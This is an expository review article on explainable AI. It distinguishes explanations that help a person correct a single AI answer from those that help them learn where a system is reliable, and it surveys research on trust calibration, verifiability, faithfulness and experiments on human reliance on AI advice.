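# AI Explanations and Future Reliance: Correcting One Answer Versus Learning When to Trust the System

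## Two things an explanation of an AI answer can do

Many AI systems give reasons along with their answers. For example, a chatbot might write out its steps, and a contract tool might quote the clause it used. Explainable AI is the field that develops such explanations and studies what people do with them. Much of this work concerns advice, where the system proposes an answer and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. An explanation can help that person judge this answer. It can also give them a better sense of where the system is reliable, which helps only with later answers.

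Suppose a reviewer asks an AI system for the last date on which her company can leave a supply contract without penalty. The contract allows 90 days from its start date. The system answers 30 June, and its explanation quotes the clause and counts the days from 1 April. The reviewer checks the contract and sees that it starts on 1 March, so she recounts and corrects the answer to 30 May.

Now suppose the system reads the date correctly and answers 30 May, which the reviewer accepts. Its explanation discusses only the main agreement and doesn't mention the two amendments in the same file. The answer is still right, because neither amendment changes the notice period. But the reviewer has learned that the system ignores amendments, and from then on she checks for them herself.

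With the misread date, the explanation served the *correction function*, which is to help a person decide whether to accept, change or reject the current answer. With the amendments, it served the *calibration function*, which is to help a person learn where the system is reliable, for use in later decisions. One explanation can do both, as this one would if the system regularly misreads dates. An explanation can also do only one. A one-off error teaches the reviewer almost nothing about the next contract, and the missing amendments gave her nothing to correct.

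In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) drew a closely related distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. They built LIME for the first, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour around that case. For the second they built SP-LIME, which picks a representative set of these explanations to help someone judge the model as a whole. They treated trust in a model largely as a question of whether to deploy it. The calibration function is finer-grained, because the reviewer keeps using the system and changes only how she treats contracts with amendments.

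Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) come closer to this in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They draw on research into how people explain things to each other and list several purposes of explanation, including learning a better internal model for future decisions. Another is persuasion, which they note may be the explainer's goal but not the listener's.

### Trust, reliance and the competence model

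Much of the vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots and industrial controllers. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on the system's answer. Either can occur without the other. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, and an employee may distrust a tool that her job requires her to use.

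People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first error *misuse* and the second *disuse*. Researchers who study AI advice use *overreliance* for accepting wrong answers and *underreliance* for rejecting right ones.

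These definitions classify a decision by its outcome. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that nobody can apply such a standard until the result is known, and that under it, a patient who went to the best doctor in the world and was unlucky chose badly. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI wherever it can be expected to do better than the person. Their objection is sound for judging conduct, but an experimenter who knows the right answers can still use the outcome-based counts. Their alternative also requires the person to have an expectation of how well the AI will do on this kind of case, which the counts leave out.

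*Trust calibration* is the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it actually is. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust or undertrust. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is how far trust attaches to particular functions or moments rather than to the system in general. The missing amendments made the reviewer's trust more specific, because she now trusts the system less on amended contracts and as much as before on plain ones.

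A questionnaire can easily miss such a change. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes much research for still measuring trust as one overall self-rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and actual performance. If the reviewer's confidence rises for plain contracts and falls for amended ones, her overall rating may not change.

People's own reports of careful trust should also be read with caution. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people about false but plausible output from chatbots. About 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One respondent trusted the information fully when a mistake would not matter, and 70 to 80% when it had to be correct. This is a reasonable way to decide how much to check, but knowing how much a mistake would matter doesn't help someone tell where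 the system makes mistakes.

A *competence model* is a person's set of beliefs about which kinds of case a system gets right and which it gets wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) write its simplest form as a function m(x) that gives "trust" or "don't trust" for each input x. Their example is a doctor who works for a year with a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. She comes to believe that she can follow it for elderly patients. She could not have learned this from the accuracy figure alone, which would calibrate her trust on average but not show her which patients the system gets wrong.

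A competence model tries to match the system's *error boundary*, the division between the inputs it handles correctly and those it does not. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) writes f(x) for the true answer and g(x) for the system's answer, so the system errs wherever f(x) ≠ g(x). An error boundary can be simple. In a game that Bansal and colleagues built to study how people learn these boundaries, the AI might fail on every object that is both blue and square. Error boundaries can also move. In the hospital example, the developer installs a new version with 98% accuracy that makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor's hard-won belief now misleads her.

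### Kinds of explanation, and what makes one good

Five kinds of explanation recur in the research.

- *Feature highlights* mark the parts of the input that weighed most in the answer, such as words in a contract.
- A *written rationale* gives reasons for the answer in ordinary prose.
- A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer.
- A *reasoning summary* is a shorter text that stands in for a chain of thought the user does not see in full.
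- A *description of the whole system* sets out how it works or where it tends to fail, apart from any single answer.

Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, stress the difference between local explanations, which concern one answer, and global ones, which concern the system. A local explanation can help with calibration as well as correction. In the amendments case, for example, one taught the reviewer something general. Explanations also differ in timing. A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification written after the answer has been fixed, as many written rationales are. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that highlights, too, usually come from techniques that researchers apply to a finished model.

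*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what led the model to its answer. If the contract system had read the amendments but left them out of its explanation, the explanation would have been unfaithful and the reviewer would have learned a false lesson. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Sun adds *utility*, which is whether the explanation helps its user achieve the intended goal.

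An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to how the model decides, so better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights because the sensible-looking ones accompany right answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model decides.

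*Verifiability* is the degree to which an explanation lets its reader check the answer with less work than solving the problem. The quoted clause and the counted days made the answer easy to check because the reviewer could compare them with the contract in a minute. Fok and Weld argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for an isolated decision.

### Accepting more and telling apart better

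When people accept more right answers after seeing explanations, the explanations may have helped them, or may only have made them readier to accept any answer. The invented counts below show the difference for a reader who sees 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Reader | Right, accepted | Right, rejected (underreliance) | Wrong, accepted (overreliance) | Wrong, rejected | Handled well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
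| Without explanations | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Accepts more of everything | 71 | 9 | 14 | 6 | 77 |
| Tells right from wrong better | 66 | 14 | 4 | 16 | 82 |

The reader who accepts more of everything accepts 85 answers instead of 70 and handles seven more cases well, but only because the system is usually right. Someone who accepted every answer unread would do better, handling 80 cases well. The reader who gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones accepts 70 answers with or without explanations, but the explanations change which ones.

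The contrast is clearer with a weaker system. Suppose only 20 of the 100 answers were right, and each reader accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The reader without explanations would handle 55 cases well. The reader who accepts more of everything would handle only about 42 well, while the reader who is better at telling right answers from wrong ones would handle about 81 well.

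Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can measure the two changes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI advice. The hit rate (HR) is the share of correct advice that people follow, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of incorrect advice that they follow. Discrimination is d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR), and the general leaning is c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)], where z converts a rate into a z-score on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and a negative c means that they tend to accept advice. In the table, d′ is about 0.67 without explanations. It barely changes for the reader who accepts more of everything (about 0.69) but rises to about 1.78 for the better discriminator.

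Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on topics from skin cancer to fake videos. If people's first choice differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those pooled rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means these people were rather poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to follow advice in general.

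Whether it would pay them simply to accept more depends on who is the better judge. For a yes-or-no task, with p_H for the person's accuracy alone and p_AI for the AI's, Berger and colleagues give the accuracy of the advised person as

p_H · p_AI + p_H · (1 − p_AI) · (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) · p_AI · HR.

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person is right and resists bad advice, and where the person is wrong and takes good advice. Each extra point of hit rate raises accuracy by (1 − p_H) · p_AI points, and each extra point of false-alarm rate lowers it by p_H · (1 − p_AI) points. In a dataset on deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. An extra point of hit rate therefore raised accuracy more than six times as much as an extra point of false-alarm rate lowered it, and blindly accepting the AI's answers would have raised accuracy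 a good deal. Blind acceptance would have lowered accuracy in judging the sentiment of book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%.

Decisions in a study can therefore improve even if the explanations only made people more likely to accept the AI's answers. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern towards either better discrimination or more acceptance across the 16 experimental conditions in their data that included explanations.

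How accurate a person and an AI are together also depends on how accurate each is alone, even when the person discriminates well between the AI's right and wrong answers. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let them see exactly when it is right. One person is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. Both rely on the AI flawlessly, and with it they reach 82% and 55%. Each pair does better than its human or its AI alone, which is called *complementary performance*, but most of the difference between 82% and 55% comes from the people's own accuracy.

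### Which studies bear on which function

An experiment on correction needs to show people right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and count separately how many they accept in each group. Many studies don't report all of this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour and kept 22 of 729 search results. They excluded several because they recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Agreement alone cannot show appropriate reliance, since it combines the table's two columns of accepted answers, right and wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers compare only the joint accuracy of person and AI with the accuracy of the person alone, which also falls short.

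Even a flawless experiment on one decision cannot by itself show whether an explanation helps someone learn when to trust the system, because it records only what the person did with that answer. The learning would affect how they judge later answers. If two reviewers both catch a misread date, but only one concludes that the system is unreliable with dates, the experiment would still score them the same. Running fifty such decisions in a row and averaging the results does not help much, because every decision still comes with its own explanation. A cleaner test would have one group work with explanations and another without, then give both groups new answers without explanations and compare which ones they accept.

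*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites recent reviews that find no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interaction. Several kinds of study still bear on calibration, including some that follow people over many decisions. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned within 50 trials to reinterpret an AI's statements of confidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to an adviser's quality only when they received *outcome feedback*, meaning they were told the correct answers afterwards. These findings concern how people learn a system's reliability, and they leave open whether an explanation speeds up that learning.

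In other experiments, researchers tell people outright where a system fails and watch whether they act on it. Observing people at work can also show habits such as the reviewer's search for amendments. Tests of *simulatability* measure how well an observer can predict a model's answers to other inputs, given its explanation of one. Mueller and colleagues recommend such prediction tasks for studying users' mental models. These tasks look past the current answer, but they measure knowledge of g, what the model will say, and the error boundary also depends on f. The reviewer may predict with confidence that the system will answer 30 May for the next contract too, but she still has to read the amendments to know whether that answer is wrong.

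## What each function requires of an explanation: the theoretical arguments

To correct an answer, a person needs only a finding about that answer, but calibration also requires a belief that holds for cases they haven't seen yet. Theorists have worked out the requirements for correction in much more detail than those for calibration.

### Checking must cost less than solving

Fok and Weld consider a person who receives an AI's answer and can judge it only by solving the problem herself. If she does that, the AI has saved her no work. If she accepts every answer without checking it, she and the AI together are only as accurate as the AI, and if she ignores every answer, they are only as accurate as she is. To be more accurate together than either is alone, she must accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation improves a single decision only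 to the extent that it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem.

Their main example is a maze. The AI is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. It answers yes and draws a line through the maze as its explanation. Finding a path may mean trying every turning, but checking a drawn one only means following it. If the line crosses a wall, the person searches for a path herself, so she does the harder work only when the AI has failed. She can benefit from this even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

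The same asymmetry appears in NP-complete problems, which nobody knows how to solve quickly in general, although a proposed solution can be checked quickly. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take exponential time, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. Computer scientists call such a colouring a certificate, and in Fok and Weld's theory a useful explanation plays the same role by letting a person check the AI's answer.

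Certificates can often confirm an answer but not refute it. A legal path proves that the maze has a way out, but the maze may still have one if the path shown is illegal. A small change to the question can also make a certificate insufficient. If the maze has three exits and the AI must name the nearest, a line to the recommended exit no longer proves the answer correct. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would make the answer checkable again. That seems only partly right, since the reader could compare the three lines but would have to trust that each was the shortest to its exit. Their theory also counts explanations that only partly help the reader check an answer, and they expect a line covering 90% of the route to be useful.

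The same form of explanation may let people check the answer to one question but not another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases can mislead someone judging whether a film review is favourable. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI calls a review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

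That review shows one of two ways checking can fail. The explanation is *plausible but wrong*. Praise is a reason to call a review positive, so the reader notices nothing wrong. An answer can also be *right for the wrong reason*. Suppose a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a blemish on the scan outside the lung. The doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, but the patient may still have cancer. If the doctor rejects the diagnosis, she may turn a right answer into a wrong one. If she suspends judgement, she has to read the scan from scratch and has saved no time.

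Nobody can check some answers when the decision is due. Whether a prisoner will reoffend depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so no explanation can verify the forecast. Fok and Weld's survey of earlier experiments fits their theory, although they decided themselves which explanations counted as checkable. They also draw on older psychology research, which found that a group could solve a mathematical problem if one member had the right answer and could demonstrate it to the others.

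*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) turns the argument into a small model. A draft contains an error with probability q. A worker who looks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an existing error. An error she finds takes R minutes to repair, and one she misses takes up c minutes later. Another minute of checking saves more than a minute on average as long as the chance that an error remains, q·e^(−V/κ), is above κ/(c − R). She should therefore stop when that chance falls to the threshold, and q affects only how long that takes.

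With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. While the AI's error rate is above that, a more accurate AI lets her work faster but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with an error. If better explanations halve κ, that share falls to about 0.42%. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo reports that it shifts under other curves.

### An objection from decision theory

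Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, deny that verifiability is what makes an explanation useful. They begin with an ideal reasoner who sees the case and the AI's answer, and who knows how often each combination of case, answer and explanation occurs with each true state of the world. Because the system computes its explanation from the case and the answer, the explanation adds nothing that this reasoner could not work out, and she performs equally well without it.

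Real people can't extract everything from a case, so an explanation may help them by making information easier to use. Making an answer checkable is only one way to do that. Guo and colleagues point out that a summary of the model's accuracy, which is the same for every case, doesn't help anyone verify a particular answer. It can still improve decisions if it shows that the model is unreliable and people then rely more on their own knowledge.

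They are right about the summary, but it works by calibration, changing how much people rely on the system in general without showing them which answer is wrong. The objection is weaker against the claim that people need something they can check to catch a particular error, especially since Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree. The ideal reasoner also knows from the start where the AI fails, so the theorem doesn't settle how useful an explanation is to someone who is still learning that.

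### Calibration needs a rule for a kind of case

Fok and Weld's argument about the maze leaves out an option they introduce later. A person who can't check an answer may still have good reason to accept it, because she knows the AI is good at this kind of case. Their preferred standard, *strategy-graded reliance*, fits such a decision because it asks whether she could expect the AI to do better than she would. They call the standard that judges reliance by its results *outcome-graded reliance*. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view and note that it doesn't record whether people spotted errors in the advice or in their own judgement.

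Fok and Weld illustrate the difference between the outcome-graded and strategy-graded standards with two identical loan applications. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, the lender should have followed the advice for one loan and rejected it for the other. A competence model cannot meet that standard, because the two loans are the same kind of case. The calibration function therefore needs the strategy-graded standard, under which the lender is graded on whether they had a good rule for loans like these.

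A rule can only be as good as the information behind it. If the lender knows only who has been more accurate overall, the best she can do is follow that party every time, so she will never be more accurate than it. She can do better if she also considers the case. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. She can also consider the answer. If an AI rarely gives false positives, a user can accept its positive answers and examine only the negative ones. Fok and Weld think adding the AI's explanation to this information rarely helps unless it lets the user check the answer. They don't examine whether explanations help people discover rules like the photographer's.

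*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a numerical definition related to *strategy-graded*. It considers only cases where the person and the AI disagree, and defines the appropriate level of reliance as the share of those cases in which a rational decision-maker would side with the AI.

Faithfulness matters more for such rules than for single answers. Fok and Weld put verifiability first in an isolated decision because an unfaithful explanation can still be checked. People often find a solution by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can still be sound. Conversely, a printout of every weight in a large linear model would be faithful but useless for checking. Fok and Weld grant that faithful explanations may help people understand the AI's capabilities better over time, but they don't develop the point.

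The contract reviewer's case shows why this is plausible. Suppose the system had copied 30 May from an older contract with the same supplier, then written out a count of days that led to that date. She could check the count and would be right to accept the answer. But if she also concluded that the system reads start dates carefully, she would trust it on the next contract, where a copied date might be wrong.

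Mistaken beliefs about reliability also make checking worse. In Lijo's model, the worker decides how long to check based on what she believes the AI's error rate is. If she thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does, she saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. If she thinks it errs ten times more often than it does, she loses only about 7 minutes. These results again assume κ = 5 and an error rate high enough that she checks at all. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer of AI-written briefs, not on people. When the reviewer was told an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before.

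### Three boundaries and what a person must already know

Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation can't serve either function for someone who knows nothing about the task. They use three concepts: the *task boundary*, f, which is the true answers; the *model boundary*, g, which is the model's answers; and *model error*, z, which marks where the two differ. A person has her own version of each, and the closer her versions are to the real ones, the better her understanding is.

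An explanation can improve her version of g, for instance by showing which features drive the model's answers. But once she has seen the answer, she already knows g for that case and needs to know f or z. Chen and colleagues prove that if the explanation comes from the model alone and she has no knowledge of the task, she can't learn more about either from it than from the answer. This is because, for a given model and input, the explanation is the same whatever the truth is. Guo and colleagues' theorem rests on a similar fact.

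Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who sorts news articles by topic without understanding any human language. A model highlights "basketball" in an article and labels the article "sports". The alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols to that label, but it cannot tell whether the link is correct.

Someone who does know the task can use an explanation to judge *relevance*, meaning whether the model used information that ought to matter, and *mechanism*, meaning whether that information ought to push the answer in this direction. Chen and colleagues call the knowledge behind both judgements human intuition, which includes expertise. Even the maze task requires some of it, since the reader must know that a path can't cross a wall.

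Intuition can also mislead. In one set of reviews of Chicago hotels, a model used the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. The word was a useful clue because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of a particular street, but most readers would call it irrelevant. They might reject the model's answer because that word was highlighted, when working out why it was useful would have taught them something new about fake reviews.

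Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, who guessed from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. An artificial model gave predictions and highlighted one of the two features. Seventy participants believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with the predictions 91% of the time when education was highlighted, and 84% of the time when age was highlighted for the same predictions. So the explanation affected people through their intuitions, but the researchers measured only agreement, not whether anyone caught an error.

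A second comparison is less reliable. The paper reports 71% agreement for people who saw the features only as "A" and "B" and 54% for the others, but its case-by-case figures for the anonymous features average about 45%.

The same limit holds over many cases. Seeing more answers and explanations helps a person understand g better, but she needs knowledge of f to identify the errors. The reviewer could recognize the missing amendments as a source of errors only by knowing that amendments can change a contract's terms. Developers who debug a model on a task they understand also have the knowledge they need. They can see that an answer is wrong, and the explanation helps them judge how far the fault extends.

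The negative result covers only explanations that come from the model alone. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest adding facts about the model's errors, for example that it is right 90% of the time when it relies on "Chicago", which even the alien could use. The theorem also doesn't cover outcome feedback, because that feedback includes the true answers.

### A worked comparison

Suppose 70% of cases are of type A, on which the AI is right 95% of the time. The other 30% are of type B, on which it is right 50% of the time. A person working alone is right 75% of the time on both. If she always accepts the AI's answer, she is right in 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5% of cases. If she has learned when to trust the AI, she accepts its answers on type A and solves type B herself, so she is right in 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 75% = 89% of cases.

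Suppose instead that she knows nothing about types but reads an explanation with every answer. The explanations expose a share d of the AI's errors and never cast doubt on a right answer. The AI errs in 18.5% of cases, and she gets 75% of the exposed ones right when she redoes them. Her accuracy is therefore 0.815 + d × 0.185 × 0.75. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same formula for a worker who gives every task to an AI and redoes those in which she detects an error. To match the 89%, the explanations must expose about 54% of the AI's errors (d = 0.075 / 0.13875).

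| Policy | Right, per 100 cases | Explanations read | Cases worked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 81.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept type A, work type B alone | 89.0 | 0 | 30 |
| Read every explanation, 54% of errors exposed | 89.0 | 100 | 10 |
| Read every explanation, all errors exposed | 95.4 | 100 | 18.5 |
| Read explanations on type B only, 54% of errors exposed there | 87.6 | 30 | 8.1 |

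The 54% figure is favourable to explanations because it assumes no false alarms. If the explanations also led her to reject and redo 10% of the AI's right answers, she would get some of them wrong, and the explanations would have to expose about 69% of the errors. The 54% figure also assumes that she does as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on any others. If those cases are hard for people too, and she gets only half of them right, the required share rises to 81%. The calculation for the learned boundary assumes that she recognizes each type before she decides, that what she learned is correct, and that the AI does not change.

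Checking takes effort on every case, whereas she learns the boundary once. But her rule leaves her with 30 cases in every 100 to work by hand, against 10 if she reads explanations that expose 54% of the errors. Reading takes less time overall if checking one explanation takes less than a fifth of the time needed to solve a case, or 12 minutes for a case that takes an hour. Huang and colleagues also show that small differences in people's ability to find errors can produce abrupt changes in behaviour, so a worker slightly below the threshold may rationally stop checking altogether.

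People can also use a competence model to decide which answers to check. Type B contains 81% of the AI's errors, so someone who reads explanations only for Type B skips 70% of the reading and keeps most of the benefit.

The outcome-graded standard would not measure the benefit of learning the boundary. A person who accepts every answer relies inappropriately in 18.5 cases out of 100, all of them overreliance. A person who follows the learned rule accepts 3.5 wrong answers on type A and sets aside 15 right answers on type B to work alone, so her total is also 18.5. Yet the learned rule produces 7.5 more right answers.

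Learning the boundary also takes some work. If she already suspects that type B is the problem and finds out the true answers, ten type B cases will usually be enough, because an AI that is right half the time gets nine or ten out of ten right only about 1% of the time. Working out which of many possible distinctions matters is harder, and here an explanation could greatly reduce the experience she needs, as one did for the contract reviewer. Showing that an AI needs no checking takes much longer. With Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, reaching 95% confidence takes 352 checked drafts in a row without an error.

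### When learning the boundary fails

The learned boundary was worth 7.5 points because the person beat the AI by 25 points on a type that made up 30% of cases. It would be worth nothing if the AI made the same number of errors but spread them evenly across types, because the AI would then be right 81.5% of the time on every type and the person would have no reason to work on any of them alone. An explanation that exposed half of the errors would still be as valuable as before. Fok and Weld list random errors among the conditions that rule out verification, but this is hard to reconcile with their own maze example, where a reader can spot an illegal path whether or not the AI's errors follow a pattern.

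Users can't tell from accuracy figures whether an AI agent fails predictably on certain tasks or at random, because the overall failure rate can be the same in both cases, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models and found that reliability, which they measured partly by consistency across runs and how well calibrated the models' confidence was, had improved much less than accuracy.

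In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured randomness more directly. They ran 2025 models at least 30 times on each question and separated consistent errors from those that varied between runs. The random share of errors grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

This makes individual errors hard to predict, but a competence model doesn't have to predict them. It is useful as long as error rates differ between types that a person can recognize. The AI in the worked example could be guessing at random on type B, and the rule would still add 7.5 points. If errors become more erratic on long tasks, the length of a task might also serve as a warning sign.

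A changing system is a more serious problem. Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy to 98% on type B but lowers it to 85% on type A. Its overall accuracy rises from 81.5% to 88.9%, but someone who keeps using the old rule falls from 89% to 82% and would now do better by accepting every answer. Ordinary retraining can shift errors in this way. Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The new versions performed better each time, but their compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Updates affect checking much less, since a reader can follow a path through a maze whichever version drew it.

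The boundary may also separate cases that look alike to the user. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models people who hand decisions to an AI without reviewing them. Each person sees only some features of a case, so she must treat all cases that share those features as one category. For example, a driver deciding whether to let the car drive itself may not know about a hidden driveway ahead. If the person in the worked example couldn't tell type A from type B, she would compare her 75% with the AI's 81.5% and accept all of the AI's answers.

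An explanation could reveal the missing distinction, but if it appears only in the explanation, she has to read one for every case. Designers can also address the problem by changing the AI. Greenwood and colleagues show that an AI built to do well in the categories where people will use it can be a far better partner than the AI that is most accurate on its own.

Finally, the person may no longer be better than the AI at anything she can recognize. If the AI's accuracy on type B rose to 80%, she should accept its answers there too, which would make her overall accuracy 90.5%. Knowing the boundary would then help only by showing her where to check, and she would need explanations that expose individual errors to do better than 90.5%.

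## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch a wrong answer

To test whether explanations help people catch a wrong answer, researchers usually have participants read a case, see an AI's answer with or without an explanation, and give a final answer. They choose the cases, or write the AI's answers themselves, so that the AI errs often enough to test people. In the experiments below, the AI was right on 50% to 84% of cases, but those figures are a poor guide to how accurate such systems are in use.

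### Counting changes of mind

A participant who agrees with the AI may not have relied on it, because she might have chosen that answer anyway. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore ask for one answer before the advice and another after it. They drop the cases in which the first answer matches the AI's and calculate two rates from the rest.

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the right answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. A low rate means underreliance.
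- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. A low rate means overreliance.

In a test of the measure, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw LIME highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The AI was right on half of the reviews. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with highlights and 29.6% without them (p = .05). Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with highlights and 71.9% without them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

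Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did not simply make people more willing to accept any advice, since that would also have lowered self-reliance. But the improvement was small. If accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, people's ability to tell the two apart (d′) rose from about 0.04 without highlights, which is almost none, to 0.23 with them, which is still very little. The gain came entirely from people accepting right advice they would otherwise have rejected, and the highlights did not help them resist wrong advice.

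### When explanations raised acceptance of everything

Many earlier experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those experiments the AI was more accurate than people working either alone or with its advice. In one experiment, on guessing people's incomes, participants were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so anything that made participants accept more of its advice would have made them more accurate.

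A series of experiments with 1,626 people in all used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. All participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

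Participants working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve their results. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting that answer. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations supporting the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

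Book reviews were an exception. Highlights supporting the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by 5 percentage points on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most of these mistakes were easy for people to see, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from the mistakes to rely on the AI less.

Some participants saw arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. They agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve. After doubting the AI's answer, they still had to find the right one, and the arguments may not have helped with that.

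### Relying too much or on the wrong answers

In these results, people seem to trust the AI too much, which a general warning might fix. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* provides a way to check this. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 20 questions, and the AI is right on 12 and the person on the other 8. Someone who always chose the right answer would follow the AI on only those 12 and get all 20 right. The person follows the AI 14 times, on 10 questions where it is right and 4 where it is wrong. The person therefore gets 14 right, 10 by following the AI and 4 by keeping their own answer.

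Someone who also had to follow the AI 14 times, but picked the questions perfectly, would get 18 right, two fewer than the perfect chooser's 20. Those two answers are the person's *reliance loss*, which comes from relying on the AI too often. She loses another four by relying on it for the wrong questions, which is her *discrimination loss*. To compare studies, the framework divides each loss by the most that combining the person and the AI could add. Here that is eight answers, the difference between the perfect chooser's 20 and the AI's 12, so the reliance loss is 25% and the discrimination loss is 50%.

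In the LSAT data from Bansal and colleagues, people relied on the AI more than they should have, but this caused very little of their loss, and almost all the rest was discrimination loss. Explanations did not significantly reduce either the loss from over-reliance or the discrimination loss. A general warning would therefore have helped little, because people needed help telling which answers were wrong. Nobody could have avoided all of the discrimination loss, because the main calculation compares people with a perfect chooser who has the benefit of hindsight. A more cautious version of the calculation led to the same conclusions.

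### When checking was cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that participants in such experiments had little reason to use the explanations, because reading one took about as much effort as doing the task. They think people weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer to them. This adds motivation to Fok and Weld's theory of verifiability, since people may not find checking worth the effort even when an explanation makes it possible.

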